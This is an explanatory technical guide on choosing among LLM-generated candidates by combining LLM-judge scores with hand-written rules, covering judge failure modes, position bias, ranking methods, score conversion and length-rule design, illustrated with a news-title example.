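# Combining LLM-judge scores with hand-written rules to choose among generated candidates

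## What is being combined, and how an LLM judge can fail

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better text from a large language model (LLM). An LLM writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, partly by chance, so the same request usually produces a different text each time. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n texts, called *candidates*, for one input, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates might be titles for a news article, replies to a customer or summaries of a long document.

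The method helps only if the candidates differ in quality and the scoring can detect the difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector picks the 0.90 candidate, while one that scores all four equally has to pick at random, which gives an expected quality of about 0.74, the same as using the first candidate generated.

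### The judge and the rules

An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads the candidates and instructions on what makes a good one, then returns scores, comparisons or a ranking. *Judges*, a documentation page from the French AI company Mistral, recommends LLM judges for criteria that are hard to express in code, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy or tone. A *rule* is a hand-written check that runs as ordinary code and always gives the same result for the same text. Typical rules test whether a title stays under a length limit or whether a required field is empty.

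Suppose a news site has an article about a bridge that closes on 3 March for six weeks of repairs. The generator has produced four titles, and the site applies two rules.

| | Candidate | At most 60 characters | Contains "Harbour Bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harbour Bridge to close for six weeks from 3 March | yes | yes |
| B | Six weeks without a bridge | yes | no |
| C | Harbour Bridge to reopen on 3 March after six weeks | yes | yes |
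| D | Everything you need to know about the Harbour Bridge closure this spring | no | yes |

An editor would print A. The rules reject B and D, but they cannot separate A from C, which says the opposite of the truth in almost the same words, because rules do not judge meaning. They can also reject correct answers over wording. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge*, a guide from the makers of a tool for testing LLM applications, points out that a correct answer to "How do I reset my password?" could be worded in thousands of ways, and a check for one exact string would reject nearly all of them. A judge that is given the article will usually notice that C is false, but it may also fail in one of three ways, which call for different remedies.

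### No usable output

Sometimes the selector can't get a score from a call to the judge. The request times out, the model refuses, or the answer is malformed or omits a candidate. For example, the judge might be asked to rank the four titles and return "A, D, B", leaving C without a rank.

How often this happens depends on the set-up and is hard to predict. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges assessed code comments in five languages and returned their findings as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Most judges rarely failed, but one, gpt-oss-20b, gave unreadable answers to more than 20% of prompts because of malformed JSON, repetition that continued until the length limit, and refusals that ignored the format. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, a large Qwen3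 model returned valid JSON with empty fields for more than 60% of the Polish items and more than 80% of the Dutch ones. A program that only checks whether the JSON parses would have accepted all of these empty answers. The problem disappeared with a different style of prompt.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lost about 24% of one judge's verdicts in a pilot study because its answers hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. Ayyagari attributes this partly to an unusually small reasoning budget. Enforcing the answer format through the provider's interface brought the rate close to zero. The problem seems small for current models in a plain two-way comparison. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent about 15,000 requests to each of seven LLM judges and report that they rarely failed to get a verdict.

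Rare failures still need explicit handling, because code can easily record them as judgments. Sample code in the Mistral documentation scores an answer from 0 to 5 and returns 0 whenever it cannot read a number. In a selector, that would rank a candidate last because of a formatting error in the judge's reply, and the scores would not show whether the zero was deserved. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges change their verdicts when the prompt is reworded, separates refusals from malformed answers for a similar reason. It counts a malformed answer as a disagreement, since the model did complete a response, and excludes refusals, since they contain no judgment. If refusal were treated as another label, a judge that refused every request would appear perfectly consistent. A selector also needs a way to pick a candidate without the judge in these cases.

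### Unstable output

In this case the judge returns a verdict, but a second call returns a different one. The site calls the judge to choose the better title, with A shown before D, and the judge picks A. When the site calls it again with D shown first, the judge picks D.

An LLM judge can change its verdict even when the input stays the same. Ayyagari sent identical comparisons to four judges ten times each, with the temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is) at zero, which many builders expect to make a model repeat itself exactly. Two runs disagreed on between 0.13% and 9.7% of items, depending on the judge. Among the items on which the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different verdicts across runs, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Those items are the close calls, which are probably more common in selection than on a leaderboard because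 the candidates often come from one model answering one prompt.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) deliberately tested close calls, using 29 pairs of answers of similar quality, two small OpenAI judges and 50 repeats per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their pair, and on one reasoning question 56% did. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats, so the disagreement reflects both randomness and the effect of order.

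That effect can be large by itself. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with no option to call a tie. The best judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 24% of pairs, and the worst did so in 53%. Lukassen and colleagues, by contrast, found that LLM judges of 2026 hardly change their verdict when the answers swap places. Newer models account for some of the difference. The material may also contribute, because each pair in the Lukassen study had one answer already labelled as better, and position matters less when there is a clear winner. Anyone running a small or older model on near-identical candidates should expect figures closer to those for the summaries.

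### Stable but wrong output

The judge may also give the same verdict every time, in every order, and be wrong. In the bridge example, it picks D on each of ten calls because its instructions call for an informative title and D sounds the most informative. The output doesn't reveal the error, which can be found only by comparing the verdict with a human choice or some other reference.

A small experiment in *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) shows what this does to a selector. The system generated four answers to each of 30 questions, and a judge with full authority picked one. The judge picked a correct answer for 3 questions. Always taking the first answer gave 4 correct answers, and taking the answer that most of the four candidates shared gave 6. With only 30 questions, the difference of one between the judge and the first answer means little. The judge returned a well-formed preference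 on all 30 questions, so a monitor that checked only for broken output would have found no problem.

These errors often depend on irrelevant features of the text. Lukassen and colleagues tested nine such features, including padding, an invented citation, a note that 90% of people prefer one of the answers, and an emotional tone. Emotional tone lowered accuracy the most in typed decision models, a newer type of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical model of this type fell from 99% accuracy to 42%. Current LLM judges were less biased, but both types tended to make errors on the same prompts.

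### Consistency and agreement

Two measurements distinguish a judge's instability from its error. *Consistency* is how often a judge gives the same verdict when asked again about the same candidates. *Agreement* is how often its verdict matches a human or other reference label.

A judge can be perfectly consistent and have any level of agreement with the editor, from 0 to 100%. For example, a judge that always picks the longer title gives the same answers when asked twice about ten pairs, so its consistency is 100%. If the editor preferred the longer title in three of the ten, the judge's agreement is 30%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Low consistency, however, limits agreement. If each pair has one right answer and the judge must choose, then exactly one of two differing calls is right, so average agreement cannot exceed c + (1 − c)/2, where c is the consistency. A judge that repeats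 itself on 60% of pairs can therefore reach at most 80% agreement.

Real judges come close to the first case. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be a perfect match. The nine human raters correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so vague human standards are unlikely to explain the gap. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-generated stories for communities in Africa. Its markings overlapped between runs at 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scored only 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in isiXhosa against human markings under strict matching. This evidence is weaker because the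 human annotators agreed with each other less than the judge agreed with itself.

Consistency can hide position bias, because a judge that always picks the first candidate will repeat its verdict as long as the order stays fixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly (above 0.95 out of 1) but deviated from an even split between the two positions by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. Repeated calls therefore have to include some with the order changed.

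Agreement with reference scores can also overstate how well a judge chooses among candidates if it is measured across many different inputs. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four candidates for each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over the whole collection, but at 0.27 among candidates for the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts whose candidates were all good or all bad, and recognizing such prompts does not help choose among their candidates. Picking the candidate the judge scored highest captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick, partly because the judge gave both candidates the same score in about two thirds of pairs.

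### Why rules help, and when they do not

Rules have none of the randomness described above. They cost almost nothing to run, and they return a result even when the judge's provider is down. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for business systems, therefore recommends using code to check anything with a verifiable structure and reserving the judge for what needs judgment.

Rules and LLM judges also make different errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training language models. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM checker on the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rules of this type fail mostly by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format, whereas the LLM's more common error was accepting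 wrong answers. This pattern does not hold for every rule. The mathematics checker compared each answer with a known solution, which a title or a customer reply does not have, and a rule that only limits length will accept a false statement if it is short enough. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it.

Combining a judge with rules helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each ranks a bad candidate first on 20 of 100 inputs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 inputs. On another 32, only one will be wrong, so the other can still pull the result towards a better candidate. But if both rank the same bad candidate first on the same 20 inputs, no weighting of the two scores will fix any of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this kind of overlap among nine judges from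 seven model families and found an average error correlation of 0.39. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), so the nine judges provided about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Combining a judge with rules is more promising than combining it with another judge, but rules are not automatically independent of the judge. Katzy and colleagues found that their judges were most reliable on errors visible at the surface, such as a stray web address, and weak on several errors of meaning. Rules also catch surface errors best, so the two can end up catching the same errors. In the bridge example, the length limit helps against a judge that favours long titles, because it counts against D. It doesn't help if the judge ranks C first,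 because A and C pass the same rules and the judge's error then determines the choice. Another rule requiring "close", "closes" or "closure" would catch C, but it would also reject "Harbour Bridge shuts for six weeks from 3 March", which is just as true as A.

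## Getting a usable ranking from the judge

A selector can query the judge in three ways, which require very different numbers of calls. In *pointwise* judging, the judge scores one candidate at a time. In *pairwise* judging, it picks the better of two candidates. In *listwise* judging, it ranks all the candidates at once.

| Method | Calls for n candidates | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
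| Pointwise | n | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Pairwise, every pair once | n(n − 1)/2 | 10 | 45 | 780 |
| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | n(n − 1) | 20 | 90 | 1,560 |
| Pairwise, knockout | n − 1 | 4 | 9 | 39 |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A knockout tournament pairs off the candidates and drops the loser of each comparison until one candidate remains.

### Scoring candidates one at a time

Pointwise judging is the simplest method to build. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, and doubling the number of candidates only doubles the number of calls. The scores also give the selector information that a comparison doesn't, so it can reject the whole batch if every candidate gets 20 out of 100.

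The typical problem with judge scores is that they tie. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it tied about two thirds of pairs. On 99% of a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the selector has to pick among them at random unless a rule breaks the tie. When the scores differed, the better answer had the higher score in 67.6% of pairs. Counting each tie as half right lowers that figure to 55.2%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

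Landesberg expresses the cost of such faults as *recovery*, the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best candidates − quality of random picks)

Each term is an average over many inputs. In the earlier example, the best candidate is worth 0.90 and a random pick about 0.74, so a judge whose picks average 0.80 recovers about 37% of the difference. Choosing by GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0% and found the best of the four answers on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random picks.

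A five-point scale is a poor choice for a selector, but going beyond 20 levels gains little. When Landesberg simulated a judge of fixed accuracy, recovery was 40.8% with 5 score levels, 54.9% with 20 and 57.3% with 100. GPT-5 already had 101 levels and left most of them unused. Asking it to think step by step before scoring didn't help either, as accuracy fell from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts, a difference small enough to be chance.

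Splitting the question into separate criteria may do more. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges assess answers against lists of criteria, either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The scale produced fewer ties in all eight of their set-ups. Judging each criterion in a separate call produced fewer ties than judging them all in one call in seven of the eight. But the scale did not make the individual judgments consistently more accurate, so some ties will have been broken in favour of the worse answer. Separate calls also multiply the cost by the number of criteria.

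Pointwise judging suits large batches, candidates that differ clearly in quality, and selectors that must notice when no candidate is acceptable.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

Pairwise judging removes most ties because the judge is asked to pick a winner. Landesberg tested both methods with GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs. Direct comparison cut the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison named a winner in 97.9% of these and was right in 78.5%. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart even though it had scored them equally. The 61.2% recovery is somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

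*MENLO* (2025), which tests how native-like AI responses sound in 47 languages, also supports comparing responses rather than scoring them one at a time. Judges matched human preferences up to 18 percentage points more often when they saw both responses. Adding worked examples to the prompt for scoring single responses barely narrowed the gap.

Both tests asked the judge to choose between two candidates, and the advantage of comparison is less certain with four. In a smaller experiment, Landesberg had judges score four candidates separately and then compare all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons on 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons on 40 prompts. Comparisons did worse even though they used more than twice as many tokens. With four comparisons per prompt, to match the budget for separate scoring, GPT-4.1-mini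 recovered 14.5% and GPT-5 recovered 73.2%.

A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts gave the opposite result, 51.3% for comparisons and 20.7% for scores, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. Results from a sample as small as 40 prompts can also be far off. GPT-5's pointwise scores recovered 79.8% on the 40 prompts but 21.0% on the full 5,000. Since neither result is conclusive, anyone choosing between the methods should try both on their own candidates.

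Direct comparison can also draw the judge's attention to differences that don't matter. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) found pairwise judging better on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat questions, but worse on LLMBar, where the bad answers are designed to look good. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a distracting feature such as an assertive tone reversed pairwise preferences more often than it reversed the order of scores. The judges also picked a winner between answers of matched quality instead of calling a tie.

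Those experiments used older models, and later studies found less length bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for longer texts in cheap judges but none in frontier ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, including the cheap ones, though they used only one prompt. A builder who uses a cheap judge should still check whether its winners are simply the longer candidates.

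Beyond about ten candidates, comparing every pair takes many judge calls. A knockout tournament among n candidates needs only n − 1 comparisons. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran a knockout where several judges each compared the two candidates on a single aspect and then voted. This worked better than both a general pairwise judge with the same budget and yes-or-no approval on the same aspects.

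In a knockout tournament, one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. If the best of eight candidates has an 80% chance of winning each match, it survives all three rounds only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A knockout also doesn't score the losers fairly, since the second-best candidate may meet the best in the first round. This is a serious drawback when rules also affect the choice, because a rule may have to promote the second-best candidate.

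Shortlisting avoids this problem for the leading candidates. *BOSS* (2026), a method for choosing among answers on a limited token budget, keeps only the answers the generator produced most often and uses the remaining tokens to compare them. Titles and customer replies rarely repeat word for word, so a selector for them could instead score every candidate first and then compare only those that tie near the top.

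Pairwise judging suits small sets of similar candidates and a capable judge.

### Ranking the whole list

Listwise judging needs only one call, in which the judge reads each candidate once, alongside all the others. This makes it attractive for short texts such as titles. With long candidates, the judge has to keep several documents apart in one prompt, and small differences are easier to miss. The answer can also be incomplete or name a candidate twice, so the selector has to check for both problems before using it.

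There is less evidence for listwise judging than for the other methods. *MENLO* leaves open whether ranking several responses at once would work better than comparing pairs. For longer lists, *RLPO* (2026), a paper on ranking product reviews, describes a compromise in which the judge ranks or selects within small groups. A selector still has to merge the groups' results.

### Order effects

Norman and colleagues give the broadest measurements of how often swapping two candidates changes the verdict. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers, with the temperature at zero and built-in reasoning off or minimal. The study reports two figures that are easy to confuse. *Position bias* is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which swapping the candidates changes the verdict.

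A judge can have low position bias overall and still often flip its verdict when the two answers are swapped. GPT-5.4-mini's wins were within 1.3 percentage points of an even split between the first and second positions, yet its verdict flipped on 13.7% of pairs. This can happen because a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others will look balanced on average. Yagubyan saw the same thing in GPT-4.1-mini, where the answer shown first won on 17 of 29 questions, close to even, but position made a statistically significant difference on 24 of the 29. Some flips are random, so the flip rate needs to be compared with how often the verdict changes when the order stays the same.

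Flips become more common on harder material. In the Norman study, the average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4% on both benchmarks.

Qwen 3 8B, the judge that combined near-perfect consistency with the strongest position bias, flipped its verdict on 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs. Its agreement with the correct answers there was 0.289 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875. A good result on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

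Published agreement figures also depend on how a study treats ties. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges agreed with humans on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. At that level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, so most of the gap must have another cause. The cause is probably that the percentages leave out pairs that humans called ties, while the kappas include them.

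The usual remedy is to ask the judge about each pair twice, with the order swapped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict that is the same both times and recording anything else as a tie. A selector can keep slightly more information by giving 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie, then averaging each candidate's points over the two orders. If the judge prefers A in one order and declares a tie in the other, A gets 0.75 and its rival 0.25. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* counts this outcome separately from a full reversal.

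Swapping the order of the candidates turns a verdict that depends on position into a tie, but doesn't show which candidate is better. If the judge always picks the candidate in the first position, every pair ties and the selector has to decide some other way. A wrong verdict that doesn't depend on position stays the same after the swap.

Shuffling the candidates once per input takes less compute, but the effect of position only averages out over thousands of inputs. That is enough for comparing two models. A selector, however, chooses separately for each input, and the order may still decide any one of those choices.

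Even five candidates can be listed in 120 orders, which is too many to try, but five calls are enough to put each candidate in each position once: ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. The selector then averages each candidate's ranks. Using only the list and its reverse takes two calls, but the middle candidate stays in the middle. Position may have only a small effect to begin with. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges produced 15,000 rankings of five responses, and each position received between 17.9% and 22.4% of the first places, where an even split would be 20%.

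Pointwise judging avoids order effects among candidates, but the order of the scoring rubric can still affect which one ranks first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the rubric and found that the top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and task. The paper suggests shuffling the rubric. A selector that does so should use the same order for all candidates for a given input, so that different orders don't skew the comparison.

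### Turning ranks and wins into scores

To combine the judge's ranking with the rules, the selector needs a *judge score*, s, from 0 to 1 for each candidate. For a ranking of n candidates, the usual formula is

s = (n − rank)/(n − 1)

With five candidates, the ranks from first to last become 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Suppose the generator adds a fifth title, E, to the bridge example: "Harbour Bridge closes 3 March for six-week repairs". The judge ranks the titles A, E, D, B, C. In a separate run, it compares all ten pairs in both orders. A beats B, C and E in both orders, but the verdict between A and D changes when the order is swapped, so each gets half a point.

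| Title | Rank | s from rank | Points from comparisons | s from points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.875 |
| E | 2 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| D | 3 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 5 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

The points are a *Borda count*. Each candidate gets one point for every rival it beats, and dividing its total by n − 1 gives s. If the comparisons contain no ties or contradictions, this gives the same s as the formula for ranks. Here the Borda count preserves the judge's uncertainty about A and D, which the single ranking does not show. It also handles contradictions. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each gets one point and the three tie.

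Borda counts become unfair when the selector has compared only some of the pairs, because one candidate may have faced weaker rivals. A *Bradley–Terry model* corrects for this by giving each candidate i a strength qᵢ, such that i beats j with probability qᵢ/(qᵢ + qⱼ). When the selector has compared every pair equally often, this model gives the same order as counting wins. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* extends the model with terms for length and position, but warns that the data don't always justify such a correction. If longer titles keep winning, the verdicts alone may not show whether those titles are better or the judge just favors length.

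Tied candidates should each get the average of their ranks, so two titles tied for second among five both get rank 2.5 and s = 0.625. An ordinary sorting function instead leaves them in the order they arrived, and the formula then gives whichever arrived first a lead of 0.25. If only one candidate remains, the formula divides by zero, so the program needs a fixed value for that case. Values of s are not comparable between inputs, because the worst of five excellent titles still gets 0.

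Converting scores to ranks also discards the size of the gaps between them. Pointwise scores of 92, 91, 60, 58 and 20 become 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so a gap of one point counts as much as a gap of 31. A rule meant to decide between the first two candidates then needs as much weight as one that would lift the third above the second. Dividing the scores by 100 keeps the gaps in proportion, but if a judge scores almost everything between 80 and 95, its scores will have little effect compared with the rules. Rescaling each set so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 solves that problem, but it can turn scores of 82 and 81 into 1 and 0.

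The gaps between scores are worth keeping only if they help predict whether the judge is right. In Landesberg's data, the top candidate's lead had a correlation of only 0.063 with whether the judge had picked correctly, so using ranks instead would have lost little. A builder can run the same check on a few hundred labelled inputs.

Rescaling the scores cannot improve the ranking, because a higher score stays higher. Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges to fit the reference labels. Their overall correlation with the labels rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points. Adding response length to the fit did change the ranking. Recovery rose by 2.6 points, but directional agreement (the share of differently scored pairs ranked in the right order) fell by 3.7 points.

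Landesberg argues that length broke ties without tracking quality. But a tie-break unrelated to quality should do no better than the random choice it replaces, so either length carried some information about quality or the small gain was chance. The two results can both be true because directional agreement leaves out ties. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs have different scores, and the better candidate has the higher score in 30 of them. Directional agreement is then 75%. If length settles the other 60 pairs and gets 36 right, agreement falls to 66%, but the selector makes 66 correct choices instead of the roughly 60 it would make by choosing at random in the tied pairs.

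### How much of the possible gain to expect

The 21.0% in Landesberg's main experiment comes from one judge and one prompt. Five other judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts and produced very different results.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
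| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Recovery closely follows the within-prompt correlation between judge scores and quality. Suppose both are normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ among candidates for the same input. A candidate whose score is t standard deviations above average then has an expected quality ρt standard deviations above average, so picking the highest score captures a share ρ of the gain from picking the best candidate. Under these assumptions, recovery equals ρ when there are no ties, and all five judges came within about six points of that. The main experiment also fits, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and a recovery of 21.0%.

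The mix of candidates matters as much as the judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although choosing among the original four was no easier. In a pilot study closer to ordinary use, all four candidates came from one model with one prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so this figure is very uncertain.

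Zhang and colleagues report much better results for judge selection. They generated up to 40 answers to each of 400 medical and scientific questions, had a judge score each answer from 0 to 100, and kept the one with the highest score. A separate, stronger model then graded the selected answer. It beat a single response in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and number of answers. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 points with 40.

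The conditions were favourable because the judge had the question's own marking scheme, which the grader also used, and the generators were small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. Most selectors have no such scheme, although putting specific criteria in the judge's prompt is a step towards one. A gain in points also doesn't show how large a gain was possible.

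The gains could also rise with n without the judges getting better at choosing. In a normal distribution, the best of 4 draws averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 40 averages 2.16, a ratio of 2.1. The reported gains have a ratio of 2.2, almost exactly what a judge would produce if its within-prompt correlation stayed the same. The result is still encouraging, because it gives no sign that larger batches made the judge more likely to mistake bad answers for good ones.

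Titles A and C in the bridge example pose a harder problem, since they are nearly identical and one is false. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested 14 judges on such near-copies, made by planting one error in each copy of a report or work log from an AI research agent. When the judges scored whole documents separately, the best of them gave the sound version a higher score in 45.7% of cases with reasoning errors, 54.5% with tool-use errors and 47.5% with errors in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so these figures are not directly comparable to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

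Accuracy dropped further when the sound version had to outscore four to seven flawed ones, especially for the long work logs. Some of that drop is expected because each added version is another chance for error. If a judge is right 90% of the time against each flawed version, and its errors are independent, it will score the sound version above all five flawed ones only 59% of the time. Judges did better when they scored individual steps or passages instead of whole documents. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reports, for example, rose from 38.0% to 55.3%. The most accurate set-ups used pairwise comparison with written reasoning, which was also among the most expensive methods.

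## Writing length limits, pattern checks and other rules

Code can count, search and parse text more reliably than a language model. In *Logical AI OS*, Yuan (2026) had two AI models, a version of Claude and a version of GPT, mark which answers a user could accept, and labelled 20 of the prompts by hand. When a prompt set a length and every answer fell short of it, Yuan accepted none, while Claude tended to accept the closest. Yuan found no acceptable answer for 7 of the 20 prompts. Claude agreed on 2 of these and GPT on 5.

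A rule that counts characters doesn't excuse a near miss. But it may count the wrong thing, so rules need testing as much as judges do. Building a set of rules takes four steps:

1. List the defects that code can detect.
2. Write one rule for each defect.
3. Run each rule on labelled examples and count its errors in both directions.
4. Decide whether failing the rule removes a candidate or only lowers its score.

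### From defects to rules

The best starting point for writing rules is a set of candidates that an editor has rejected, with the reasons. Reasons like "too long" and "wrong date" can become rules, while "dull" is better left to the LLM judge. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026), code checks some of the 21 requirements for business texts, such as paragraph length, list format and keywords, and an LLM judge checks the others, such as tone, contradictions and unsupported claims.

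Each defect should have only one rule because the rule score is the share of rules a candidate passes. A limit of 60 characters and another of 10 words would count the same long title as two failures.

| Defect | Rule | Good text it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Too long | Count the characters after trimming spaces | A full answer to a two-part question |
| Missing information | Search for a required name or number | "The harbour crossing" instead of "Harbour Bridge" |
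| Forbidden wording | Search for listed words | "Freeze", if the list contains "free" |
| Broken structure | Parse the JSON and check that every field has content | Valid JSON inside a code block |
| Repetition | Look for repeated sentences or long runs of words | Song lyrics with a chorus |
| Copied prompt text | Look for eight consecutive words from the instructions | A disclaimer that the instructions supplied |
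| Leftover template text | Search for "[Name]", "TODO" or double braces | An email that needs a placeholder |

In the last row, the rule conflicts with a requirement in the Purpura study that the text address its recipient as {{FirstName}}. A search for double braces would reject that text, so the rule needs a list of permitted placeholders.

A rule can return a fraction instead of a pass or fail. Purpura and colleagues score a list by the share of its lines that start with a dash, and they give JSON with a small syntax error more credit than JSON with a badly wrong structure. Partial credit makes sense for a list, but not for JSON that another program has to read, because even a small error makes the file unusable.

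Converting these fractional scores to pass or fail at a low threshold can hide failures. Purpura and colleagues count any score of 0.5 or more as a pass, so a text can pass their 25-word sentence limit even if half its sentences are too long. That may be why all seven models they tested passed this check more than 99% of the time.

The rule also has to read the right part of the output. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a checker for mathematics answers that reads the last boxed expression or, if there is none, the text after "the final answer is". It doesn't fall back on the last number in the text, because a number from the working could match the correct answer by accident. A rule for titles should likewise read only the title, not an introduction such as "Here is a title". The mathematics checker also stops any symbolic comparison after five seconds. Pattern searches need a time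 limit too, because a badly written pattern can take very long on unusual text.

### Length

Characters are the natural unit for limiting the length of a title that has to fit a space on a page, and words are the natural unit for a summary. Tokens suit limits on cost, but different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

The rule and the instructions to the generator must count length in the same way. Yuan's system checked answers against the user's requests and had the model rewrite those that failed. The first checker made errors, including counting punctuation towards length. After Yuan corrected it, the checker counted 209 of one 7-billion-parameter model's 329 original answers as meeting every request, up from 186. The measured gain from the system fell from 81 answers to 54, partly because the part that controlled length during generation still counted punctuation.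 When both parts counted length in the same way, the gain was 75.

A hard limit treats a title of 61 characters like one of 200. A gradual penalty grows with the excess:

p = min(1, max(0, (ℓ − L)/B))

Here ℓ is the candidate's length, L is the longest length without a penalty, and B is the extra length over which the penalty p rises from 0 to 1. The rule's score is 1 − p. In the bridge example, title D has 72 characters, so with L = 60 and B = 20 its penalty is 12/20 = 0.6 and its score is 0.4. A title of 61 characters would score 0.95.

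The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes documents, uses a penalty of this shape that starts at the allowed length. *FLOORA* (2026), on a model that designs floor plans, starts the penalty below the maximum length so that it reaches its full value at the maximum. The second version suits a page that cuts off long titles. If the page cuts them off at 70 characters, setting L = 60 and B = 10 gives the full penalty to any title of 70 characters or more.

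Past data can help set L and B. *Lean Finder V2* (2026), which describes a search tool for a library of formal mathematics, penalizes a model for writing overlong search queries. Of the queries people had typed, 90% had at most 37 tokens and 95% had at most 45. The penalty starts at 40 tokens and reaches its maximum at 50, so queries of ordinary length are not penalized. The maximum deduction is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which keeps length a secondary concern. A news site could set L and B from the lengths of the titles it has already published.

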